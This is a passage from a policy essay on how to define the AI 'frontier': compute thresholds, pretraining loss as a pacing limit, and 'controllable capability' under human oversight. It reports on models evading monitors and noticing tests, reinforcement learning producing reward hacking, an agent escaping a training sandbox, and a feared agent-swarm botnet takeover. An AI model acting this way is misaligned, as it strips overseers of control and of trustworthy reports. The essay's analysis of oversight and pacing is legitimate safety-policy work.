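The laws' compute thresholds include reinforcement learning. All three states name it in their definitions, and the EU's general rule covers it. The formula misses it because it was designed for pretraining, so a developer that counted only the pretraining compute given by the formula would be underreporting.

A threshold on training compute does not count the compute a model uses to answer questions. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls the improvement from this compute "inference gain". In one of its examples, a model with about 4 billion parameters performed about as well as OpenAI's much stronger o3-mini after researchers let it combine many attempts at an answer. In another, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several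 benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

Adding this compute to the legal total wouldn't help much. Producing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, ignoring the extra compute needed for long contexts. If a model the size of the planned one had produced the 130 billion tokens behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, it would have needed about 10^23 operations, or 0.2% of its pretraining compute. The total would hardly have changed, even though the achievement was extraordinary. Including the compute used to answer all users would change the total a lot, but would mostly measure the model's popularity.

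Inference gain is one type of what Goemans and colleagues call "non-model gains", improvements that do not come from a better base model. Another is "systems gain", which comes from tools, instructions and groups of agents working together. For example, Google's Big Sleep, which combines a language model with a code browser and a debugger, found a previously unknown software flaw. In 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex attack system around Anthropic's Claude Code. More recently, GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 jumped after a change of harness.

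They call the third kind "asset gain", which comes from giving a model something its developer never had, such as classified data or a government's knowledge of weapons. They cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would have. Such gains are very hard to estimate in advance, because the people who test the model before release don't have the assets.

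These examples show that two systems built on the same model can pose very different risks, but they are weaker evidence against using compute to decide which models to examine first. Goemans and colleagues accept that most systems built on frontier models do not meaningfully extend what AI can do, and that complex systems gain more when the underlying model is better. A law that covers the strongest base models will therefore often cover the models behind the strongest systems too. But falling below the threshold does not show that a model is harmless, particularly when its weights are public and anyone can build on them.

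### Relative thresholds, capability tests and rules for companies

The threshold could instead rise with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning studied one that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. They forecast that it would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028, with a range of 6 to 35. A steady number would make it easier for a regulator to plan its staffing.

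A relative line, however, can stop covering a model that hasn't changed. If the largest run so far took 5 × 10^26 operations, the line would be 5 × 10^25, and the planned model with its reinforcement learning would be covered. If a rival then trained a model with 2 × 10^27, the line would rise to 2 × 10^26 and the first model would no longer be covered. Companies rarely publish these figures, so its developer might not know, and the regulator would have to collect the figures and announce the line. A relative threshold therefore suits a law meant to cover the leaders much better than one meant to cover dangerous models.

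Maldonado argues that the current legal thresholds have no strong technical basis and that models with identical abilities can end up under different rules. She proposes that Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to consult industry, write a definition based on the abilities relevant to catastrophic risk, and update it regularly. Companies' own safety frameworks already use capability thresholds.

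Policymakers have already tried to define covered models by capability as well as compute. Biden's executive order had a broad definition that covered models able to help a novice make weapons, carry out powerful cyberattacks or evade human control, even if safeguards blocked those uses. Until officials set technical conditions, it used a placeholder threshold of 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. An early draft of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered any model expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. It would therefore have covered models that reached that performance with less compute because of better algorithms. After companies objected to the bill, legislators replaced the clause with a minimum training cost of $100 million, which narrowed the definition instead of broadening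 it.

Developers cannot run capability tests before training a model, which is the problem that led lawmakers to use compute. The company that would bear the duties may also run the tests. The EU's combination of compute and capability evidence therefore looks sensible. Compute determines early who has to notify the regulator, and evidence about capability can then bring a model under the duties or exempt it. The approach depends on whether the Commission has the staff and expertise to judge such evidence and is willing to designate models below the compute threshold.

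The third alternative is to regulate the company. Goemans and colleagues favour adding this "entity governance" to rules for models because a developer cannot foresee before release everything that others will build with its model. They also favour rules for systems, agents and cloud providers. Rules for a company can also cover how it secures its weights and what its staff do with internal models, across all its models. Most of the paper's authors work at Google DeepMind, which might welcome sharing responsibility with the businesses that build on its models, but entity governance would put more duties on companies like Google.

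The American laws already partly work this way. They require large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, and their revenue condition depends only on the company. But a revenue test misses well-funded start-ups, and the compute threshold in these laws still identifies companies by their models. A test based on spending on AI research would catch those start-ups, though it would miss a small group that downloads an open-weight model and builds something dangerous with it. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) list the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions California faces as it puts SB 53 into practice.

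### The federal review

In the US, Executive Order 14409 of 2026 set up voluntary federal reviews of frontier models. According to Crowell & Moring, the order does not define the models it covers by a compute figure. It leaves the director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency that specialises in codes and communications, to decide which models are covered.

The order doesn't include the director's criteria, so a developer can't tell from it whether its model is covered, and outsiders can't work out how many models are. An agency that knows of a particular danger, such as a new way to break into military networks, may have good reason not to publish a threshold that reveals it. An agency can also react to a new model much faster than a legislature can amend a statute. But this approach loses the main advantage of a compute threshold, which is that a company can find out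 whether its model will be covered before it pays to train it.

That loss is tolerable while the review is voluntary, because nobody is punished for guessing wrong. A compulsory scheme would need a threshold that companies can check for themselves. The draft of the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House bill, would return to the threshold of 10^26 operations, according to Maldonado.

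## The frontier as a base model's prediction error

A compute threshold treats two training runs of the same size alike, even if one developer has far better algorithms and data. Pretraining loss reflects the difference, because it measures how badly the finished base model predicts text it has not seen. On the prediction account, a base model is at the frontier if no other base model has a clearly lower loss on the same text. Reinforcement learning, tools and harnesses don't count, because they come after pretraining. Release doesn't matter either, since a developer can measure the loss of an unreleased model.

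Companies rarely publish these numbers. The current debate began on 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which gave the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers use such figures to agree on limits. Kaplan, his counterpart at Anthropic, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which gave Anthropic's own curve and raised several objections.

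### Calculating loss and perplexity

A base model reads a text one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to turn this into a score. For each token in the text, take the probability the model gave it beforehand, take the negative natural logarithm, and average the results:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

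perplexity = e^loss

Here N is the number of tokens. Researchers also call this average cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity.

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 90%, 50%, 10% and 80%. The negative logarithms are 0.105, 0.693, 2.303 and 0.223, so the loss, their average, is 0.83 and the perplexity is about 2.3. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.3 equally likely tokens. More than two thirds of the loss comes from the token with a probability of 10%. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

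On OpenAI's chart, GPT-4o has a loss of about 0.904 and GPT-4.5 about 0.876, which are perplexities of 2.47 and 2.40. Even this small a gap can hide a big change on a few tokens, because the loss is an average and most tokens in a program are easy to predict. Suppose 20 tokens in every 1,000 depend on understanding what the program does, and a new model raises its probability for those from 10% to 50%. Its loss falls by 20 × ln 5 / 1,000, or 0.032, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. But a model could lower its loss by almost as much, 0.030, by learning the programmers' layout habits and raising its probability for 200 layout tokens in every 1,000 from 80% to 93%.

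### Why better prediction brings broader ability

Knowing what a program's earlier functions do helps a model predict the next line, and being able to calculate helps it predict the last line of a calculation. Any skill that improves a model's predictions lowers its loss, and a great many skills do this on a large collection of text, even though pretraining doesn't specify which ones to learn.

Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor. A good predictor can store a text in fewer bits because it can give short codes to the tokens it predicts with high probability. At GPT-4o's loss, 1,000 tokens of OpenAI's code would take about 1,304 bits, and at GPT-4.5's about 1,264. He thinks the many other techniques in modern AI mostly use intelligence that comes from pretraining. Raschka makes a similar division, in which pretraining gives the model knowledge that later training lets it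 access and the harness lets it apply.

Loss predicts any particular ability much less reliably. Developers can forecast the loss of a large training run from much smaller ones, and Kaplan agrees that loss helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But the forecast is a single number, and models with the same loss could have different mixes of skills. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who pointed out that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

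### OpenAI's figures and the proposed limits

OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code, which it had held out of training. Private code is a sensible choice because a model can't have learned it from the public internet. But the sample is small, as OpenAI admits, and it covers only code. A model that had improved greatly at biology or persuasion might show little change on it.

The curve is nearly flat for almost three years, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. GPT-4.5 is an exception, with a loss close to that of the much later GPT-5.5. The loss drops quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards, and an unreleased model has a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra.

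In his post, Pachocki predicts "further transformative capabilities" once loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, a perplexity of about 2 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He doesn't know what these capabilities will be and says that developers may not be testing for them. He also expects the main current methods of auditing alignment to work less well, and models to notice more often that they are being tested.

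He therefore wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. No developer would cross the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Further limits would follow. This is a form of pacing, in which developers slow capability gains so that safety work can keep up.

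*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki concedes: companies' figures are hard to compare, a loss value isn't tied to tests that people could act on, progress outside pretraining doesn't show up, and nobody knows how low loss can go. The last difficulty affects how to read the whole loss curve. Some text is unpredictable even in principle, such as a programmer's arbitrary choice of a name, so the loss has a floor above zero. A fall from 0.9 to 0.7 removes two thirds of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.6, but only 40% if it is 0.4.

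### How fast loss is falling

METR fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data, leaving out the unreleased model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.9 to 0.7 would take nine years at the earlier rate and about 15 months at the later one.

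The factor of seven is imprecise, since METR's range is four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new one cuts code into fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, and the chart may understate progress in the early years. That would make the old rate too low and the acceleration too large. The tokenizer change wouldn't explain the steep fall in 2026, which came long after it.

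gw (2026) gives a more mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, around March 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research and a stock of unused computing power within a few months. On this view, the kink reflects a company catching up. gw criticises METR for leaving this possibility out of its report. If gw is right, the long-run average is a better guide to the future than either line. METR's two rates imply an average fall of about 0.05 a year from the release of GPT-3.5 to November 2026, twice the slow rate and a third of the fast one.

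Anthropic's curve gives some support to this. METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, perhaps partly because Anthropic's had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was flat. Anthropic would then have had less catching up to do. But catching up can't easily explain why its loss fell faster at all, so some of the speed-up probably reflects faster research, though the two curves together make a sevenfold acceleration doubtful.

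### Models that loss puts in the wrong order

Kaplan's main objection is that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on a capability index called AECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

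GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, yet it scores 12 points below o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, but they score 130, 133 and 140.

The result doesn't depend on Anthropic's choice of index. Epoch AI scores o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1 on ECI, close to Kaplan's numbers. An error of two points wouldn't make the ranking by loss correct.

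Loss ranks models more accurately when they have had similar training after pretraining. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were both released without the long reasoning that distinguishes o1 and o3, and GPT-4.5, which has the lower loss, scores 10 points higher. A defender of the prediction account could fairly add that loss is meant to compare the potential of base models, not the abilities of finished ones. GPT-4.5's base might well have produced a better model than o3 if OpenAI had given it the same reinforcement learning. But loss can't be used to judge what AI can do now, because it would put GPT-4.5 level with GPT-5.5.

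The reverse problem appears in 2026, when the loss of OpenAI's models fell sharply but the trends in ECI and METR's index, the MCI, did not change. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and the index rose by 10 points. At that ratio, a fall of 0.156 a year would add about 56 points a year. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. One pair of models is a poor basis for estimating the ratio, but an effect anywhere near that size should have been visible.

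Three METR researchers proposed an explanation in a 5 December note, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for instance to reason at length before answering. Improving this skill can raise benchmark scores with little change in loss. If OpenAI's models gained mostly from this skill in 2024 and 2025 and more from pretraining in 2026, capability could have risen steadily while loss fell in a burst. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format that gets less review than its reports.

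The first half of the explanation fits other evidence. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a running page of comments, breaks the ECI trend down by company. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when its loss was almost flat. Anthropic's did so only in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that this was the same gain from reinforcement learning. The second half is harder to test, because it requires that gains from reasoning slowed just as gains from pretraining sped up. The indexes may also be slow to reflect what better base models can do, since many of their tests are nearly saturated.

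### Comparing one company with another

Kaplan warns that each company measures loss on its own data. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, notes that readers can therefore compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. The published figures don't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic has the better base model, which is a serious defect in defining the frontier by loss.

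Even on the same text, losses per token aren't directly comparable between companies, because they cut text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a file of 10,000 characters equally well, each with a total loss of 2,260. If one tokenizer cuts the file into 2,500 tokens, the loss per token is 0.904. If the other cuts it into 3,000, the loss per token is 0.753, much closer to Pachocki's window. Dividing by characters instead gives both models a loss of 0.226 per character.

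Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think a reasonable third party could fairly easily create a shared dataset for all the leading companies. That seems right for a one-off comparison between companies that cooperate, but creating one becomes harder once the result matters to them.

According to Kaplan, companies can shift their loss by changing how they set up training or format the evaluation. A company that wants to be seen as the leader would like a low loss, and on a test made of code it could get one by putting more code into its training data. A company under a limit would prefer a high loss. Larsen and colleagues describe a crude way to get one, which is to train a model never to use the letter Z. The model could still be extremely capable, but it would give every Z a probability of zero. Because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, a single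 Z in the test text would make the model's loss infinite, and it would appear to be the worst predictor.

An inspector would notice that trick at once, but subtler versions probably exist. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly train the model further to bring out any abilities its developer has hidden. Even honest companies could disagree about what counts as gaming. For example, a developer might have good technical reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, which would make its ordinary next-token loss harder to interpret.

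### What a limit on loss would do

One clear advantage of limiting loss rather than compute is that developers can't get around the limit with better algorithms. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who prefers a limit on loss because much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

But developers would still want better models, and a limit on pretraining would push them towards reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this could be the more dangerous route. Reinforcement learning rewards results, so it can teach a model to get the reward in ways its developers didn't intend. A limit meant to allow more time for safety work could produce models that are worse at prediction and harder to trust.

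Reinforcement learning might also be enough on its own. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that further training could already turn one of today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher. That system could then probably build even more capable ones without breaking the limit on loss.

Capability could also jump when the limit ends, because developers could spend the waiting time finding better training methods and saving them. Suppose a limit holds loss at 0.80 for a year while researchers find improvements that would lower it by another 0.10. The first large run after the limit would bring loss almost straight down to 0.70, and safety researchers would have to deal with gains in one step that might otherwise have come in several. Someone could also leak or steal the unused methods, or a company could break the agreement and pull ahead quickly.

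Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, even in a simple version in which companies agree not to train models with lower loss for a few months. A delay followed by faster progress is harmful only if the harm from the faster progress outweighs the benefit of the delay, and developers could lift the limit gradually. Larsen and colleagues would like the proposal much better if it also restricted research on pretraining algorithms. Their view seems reasonable, provided nobody mistakes a limit on loss for a limit on capability. The figures for GPT-4o and o3 show that a model can gain 22 index points without approaching a limit on loss.

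Kaplan and Pachocki are closer than Faisal's summary suggests. Faisal summarizes Kaplan's answer as saying that the brake would not work, but Pachocki asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and Kaplan says a complete scheme would have to reduce the drawbacks. According to oaoage, Kaplan would add measures of overall capability, of a model's ability to evade monitoring, and of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also intends to share data with OpenAI and others.

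Some of this work had already begun. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of its agents, and how it divides its computing power. These measures cover some of what loss misses, but they describe a company as much as a model, and someone would have to decide how much each one counts before combining them into a limit. In his post, Pachocki doesn't say who would make that decision or judge when developers have reached the milestone that would let them go further.

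## The frontier as capability under human control

Pachocki's proposed limits on loss would make developers wait until people can monitor AI better. The control account includes the same concern in its definition of "frontier", which counts an ability only if people can oversee its use.

### Controllable capability

A statement of controllable capability has to specify four things: the system, a set of tasks, a form of oversight and a tolerated rate of serious failure. The form of oversight covers who watches the system, what tools they have and how they can intervene. The overseers may also tighten the system's permissions, for example by limiting which files it can change. Controllable capability is the highest success rate the system can reach on the tasks while its serious failures stay within the limit:

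controllable capability = highest success rate among permission settings with serious failures ≤ limit

Raw capability is the highest success rate under any setting, so controllable capability can equal it but never exceed it.

A serious failure is different from an unfinished task. A system that gives up on a spreadsheet has failed at the task but done no damage. A system that deletes the company's records, breaks into another firm's server or hides its actions from its supervisors has failed seriously, even if it completes the spreadsheet perfectly and the attempt also counts as a success. The list of serious failures has to be fixed before testing starts, or a developer could reclassify an embarrassing one afterwards.

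Take two invented systems that attempt the same office tasks under the same oversight, with a limit of 0.5% on serious failures.

| Invented system and setting | Tasks completed | Serious failures | Within the 0.5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A, broad permissions | 80% | 3% | No |
| System A, tight permissions | 50% | 0.4% | Yes |
| System B | 65% | 0.2% | Yes |

System A scores 80% on raw capability, compared with 65% for System B. But A can stay within the limit only under tight permissions, which reduce its score to 50%, so B leads on controllable capability with 65%.

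Out of 10,000 tasks, system A with broad permissions would complete 8,000 and cause 300 serious failures, while system B would complete 6,500 and cause 20. Choosing A adds 1,500 completed tasks and 280 serious failures, or roughly one serious failure for every five extra tasks completed. A customer who can easily undo the damage might accept that, but a hospital would not.

Which system leads depends on the limit. At 0.1%, neither system has a setting that qualifies. At any limit from 0.2% up to just under 3%, B is ahead. At 3% or more, A is ahead on both measures.

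An average rate can also hide where the failures occur. A's developer could use broad permissions for one task in 26 and tight permissions for the rest, and the overall rate would be exactly 0.5%. If all the tasks with broad permissions were bank transfers, the system would pass the test while 3% of its transfers went badly wrong. Setting a separate limit for each kind of task would prevent this.

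Better oversight can also change the ranking. Suppose A's developer adds a monitor that stops five out of six serious failures and doesn't interfere with good work. A's failure rate under broad permissions falls from 3% to 0.5%, which raises its controllable capability from 50% to 80% and puts it ahead of B. If the developer's next model is better at its job but also better at evading the monitor, controllable capability can fall even though raw capability has risen.

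### What makes oversight meaningful

The value of this definition depends on the oversight it requires. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, is an influential account of what real control requires. It deals mainly with autonomous weapons and self-driving cars, and sets two conditions, called tracking and tracing.

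Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its situation. A weapon that keeps firing after its target surrenders fails this condition if its users have good reason to stop. Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and their own responsibility for its effects. Neither condition requires someone to steer the system from moment to moment, and having a person present doesn't guarantee either.

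Suppose an AI agent proposes 1,000 actions in an eight-hour working day, 10 of them harmful, and an employee has to approve each one. The employee has about 29 seconds per action. If the employee approves everything, all 10 harmful actions go ahead, just as they would with no reviewer, so the approvals don't count as oversight. Tracking fails because the employee's reasons for refusing an action never affect what the agent does. Tracing probably fails too, because nobody can understand complicated actions that quickly.

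A high approval rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is careless, since a very safe system may propose nothing worth refusing. Effective review depends on whether the reviewer would have noticed and refused a harmful action.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. Developers have to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their abilities and limits, notice when something goes wrong, and interpret their output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system safely. The article mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, it generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before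 anyone acts on it.

The article's requirements depend on what people use a system for, so a model doesn't fall under them just because it is highly capable. A stop button also does little good if an agent can finish the damage before anyone presses it. The faster a system acts, the more its overseers have to depend on permissions they set beforehand.

The campaign declaration *Say No To Reckless AI* calls for people to have both "authority and capacity to understand, guide, proscribe, and override AI systems". A person can have the capacity without the authority, as when an engineer spots a problem but needs a sales director's permission to halt the system.

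Microsoft's policy paper *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (December 2026) describes what this could look like for AI agents. Every agent would have its own identity, an accountable owner, a defined purpose and only the permissions its task requires. Controls outside the model would enforce those permissions, watch for consequential actions and keep records that others could verify. For a system that could do great harm, someone outside it would also hold a tested "safety brake" to pause, isolate or shut it down. An accountable owner satisfies the tracing condition only if that owner understands the agent. Keeping the controls outside the model makes sense because a misbehaving model's reports of its own actions may also be false.

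Control is also different from alignment. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a post in which OpenAI's leaders warn that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". In the two philosophers' terms, such a system might satisfy tracking, because it would respond to people's reasons, but fail tracing, because nobody would understand it well enough to take responsibility for it.

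### Three claims about control

Concern about control can lead to three different claims. The naming thesis is that "frontier" should mean controllable capability. The pacing thesis is that raw capability should not advance faster than people's ability to control it. The credit thesis is that recognition for leadership should go to controlled systems, whatever "frontier" means. Someone could accept any one of these and reject the other two. For example, a forecaster might want companies to slow down but still want a word for the strongest existing system.

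In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for pacing. He explained in September that this means companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators confirm it. It doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. He uses "the frontier" in both the title and the text to mean raw capability, which is why he thinks it needs pacing.

Amodei is also sympathetic to the credit thesis. In his second essay, he describes a "race to the top" in which companies compete to be known for responsible practices. He wants Anthropic to show that such practices are possible and to use market-like pressure to spread them. He says this doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

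OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, also supports a version of the pacing thesis. The company wants to keep building smarter AI but to limit how far superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) exceeds human abilities. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, sets out OpenAI's two principles: the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each capability threshold. As in Pachocki's proposal, the first threshold would depend on monitoring. OpenAI calls on "every frontier lab" to commit to keeping people in control, which suggests that a lab can count as frontier without having its systems under control.

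Microsoft's language comes closest to the naming thesis. In its paper, the company asks governments to help "set and stay within a safe frontier", but the word "safe" would be redundant if "frontier" already implied control. Microsoft also calls for compulsory government tests at the "true frontier" and says "frontier-defining models" may have new abilities and poorly understood risks. In these phrases, "frontier" means raw capability, and the safe frontier is a boundary that people would draw inside it.

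Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, goes further than the pacing thesis. Herrera's *Microsoft AI chief* (2026) reports that he told Fortune in September that the industry doesn't want to create something it can't control. According to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026), he later told Axios that developers should not build a model they cannot align and should stop entirely in that case. Taken literally, this sets a condition on each model, and waiting satisfies that condition only if it produces control. Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, similarly considers AI outside human control not worth pursuing and supports deliberate pacing.

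Most of these people and companies hold the pacing thesis and still use "frontier" to mean raw capability. They have little choice, because if the word meant controllable capability, "pacing the frontier" would mean slowing the growth of what people can safely use, which is the opposite of what they want.

### The case for and against pacing

People who favour pacing don't all mean the same thing by it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction create AIs above a specified capability level. Amodei's version depends on whether companies have taken enough time over safety. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted by Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, means a temporary slowdown to a rate that would still be "much faster than even today's rate". Pacing in Ball's sense would limit an acceleration that hasn't fully happened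 yet.

Amodei bases his case on two developments. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). The second is the break-in at Hugging Face. He worries that within 6–12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is one executive's judgement about a future system, and nobody can check it yet. But his argument depends only on the weaker premise that more capable agents with the same faults would do more damage.

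Amodei also explains why he supports slowing down now but saw little sense in it in 2023. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. Current models can do both, and he calls them an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

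How much pacing helps depends on how much it also slows controllable capability. Suppose raw capability rises by 14 points a year on some index and controllable capability by 10, so the gap grows by 4 points a year. If developers slow raw capability to 10 points a year and controllable capability keeps its pace, the gap stops growing. But safety researchers also learn from new models and use them as tools. If the slowdown reduces the growth of controllable capability to 8 points a year, the gap still grows by 2 points a year, and pacing helps only half as much. If Amodei is right about how much researchers can still learn from existing models, the slowdown should reduce that growth only slightly.

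The calculation also shows a limit of the pacing thesis. Improving control at the same rate as capability keeps the gap from widening but doesn't close it, so if today's strongest models are already beyond effective control, they remain so. Someone who agrees with Suleyman would want raw capability to stop increasing until control caught up.

Competition makes it difficult for any one company to slow down. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Constantin reports that in September OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped a training sandbox, and that the company says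 it did so "at a real competitive cost".

Pacing may even appeal to people who want rapid progress. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums up that view as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". A disaster that led governments to ban whole areas of research would presumably delay progress more than a few months of extra testing would.

Critics suspect that pacing would protect the companies already in front. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) points out that a pause is convenient for a company with billions of dollars coming in, because that revenue would continue while its competitors stood still. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes this case most fully. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and that the company can revise them when they get in its way. He notes that Amodei's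 concern hasn't delayed Anthropic's plans to go public.

Smaller companies have a related complaint about the extra burden of regulation. Amodei says that Anthropic has tried to spare them, and cites the revenue-based exemptions in the California and New York laws. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that start-ups dispute whether such exemptions free them from the burden.

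Whether pacing favours the leader depends on what it limits. Suppose the leading company is at 100 points on some index and its rival is at 90. If both may advance by at most 5 points a year, the leader can keep its 10-point lead for as long as the rule lasts. If instead neither may go above 105, the rival can catch up while the leader waits at 105. Critics of incumbent advantage therefore have good reason to oppose a shared limit on annual gains, but less reason to oppose a ceiling. Compliance costs favour large companies under either rule, because they can more easily afford auditors.

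Willison (2026) quotes a proposal by the AI researcher Jeremy Howard meant to solve both problems. The company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else would have access to it. Howard says the frontier would then stop advancing by definition, and no company could use its lead to get further ahead. He complains that Anthropic did the reverse in June by using its top model for such research and restricting others.

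The second half of Howard's claim is more convincing than the first. Rivals could use the top model to build a better one, so the frontier could keep moving, with a different company in front each time. Wide access would also give more people a model that its own developer might not be able to control. Howard doesn't want a slowdown himself, but presents the plan as one that people who do should support.

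Other critics think the current proposals ask too little. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls OpenAI's principles a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He has a point, because the first limit can't be enforced as written. Constantin notes that OpenAI doesn't say where that limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to one that didn't. The second principle could still constrain companies if a government set the thresholds and decided what counts as sufficient evidence of safety.

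*Say No To Reckless AI* asks for much more, a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for building it. President Trump, by contrast, dismissed talk of an AI doomsday as exaggerated, Herrera reports. Amodei rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, but he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

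Much of the practical dispute is about a narrower question, which the introduction to the Institute for Progress' *Should we pace AI self improvement* identifies as whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI. Microsoft wants governments to set graduated limits on autonomous AI research while leaving room for research that people direct with AI's help. One of Amodei's five principles for legislation is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. This narrower policy fits the pacing thesis well, because raw capability is most likely to grow faster than people's ability to control it when AI research runs without them.

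Suspicion of incumbents is a stronger argument against letting the leading companies write the rules than against slowing down, since a proposal can serve a company's interests and still be right. So somebody other than Anthropic, OpenAI or Microsoft should choose the limits and judge whether companies have met them.

### Should "frontier" mean controllable capability?

The naming thesis needs its own argument, since one can accept everything said for pacing and leave the word alone. The argument has three premises:

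1. People cannot rely on an ability that they cannot control.
2. Companies compete for whatever "frontier" stands for.
3. If companies are going to compete for a title, it should reward abilities that people can rely on.

Together they suggest that "frontier" should stand for controllable capability.

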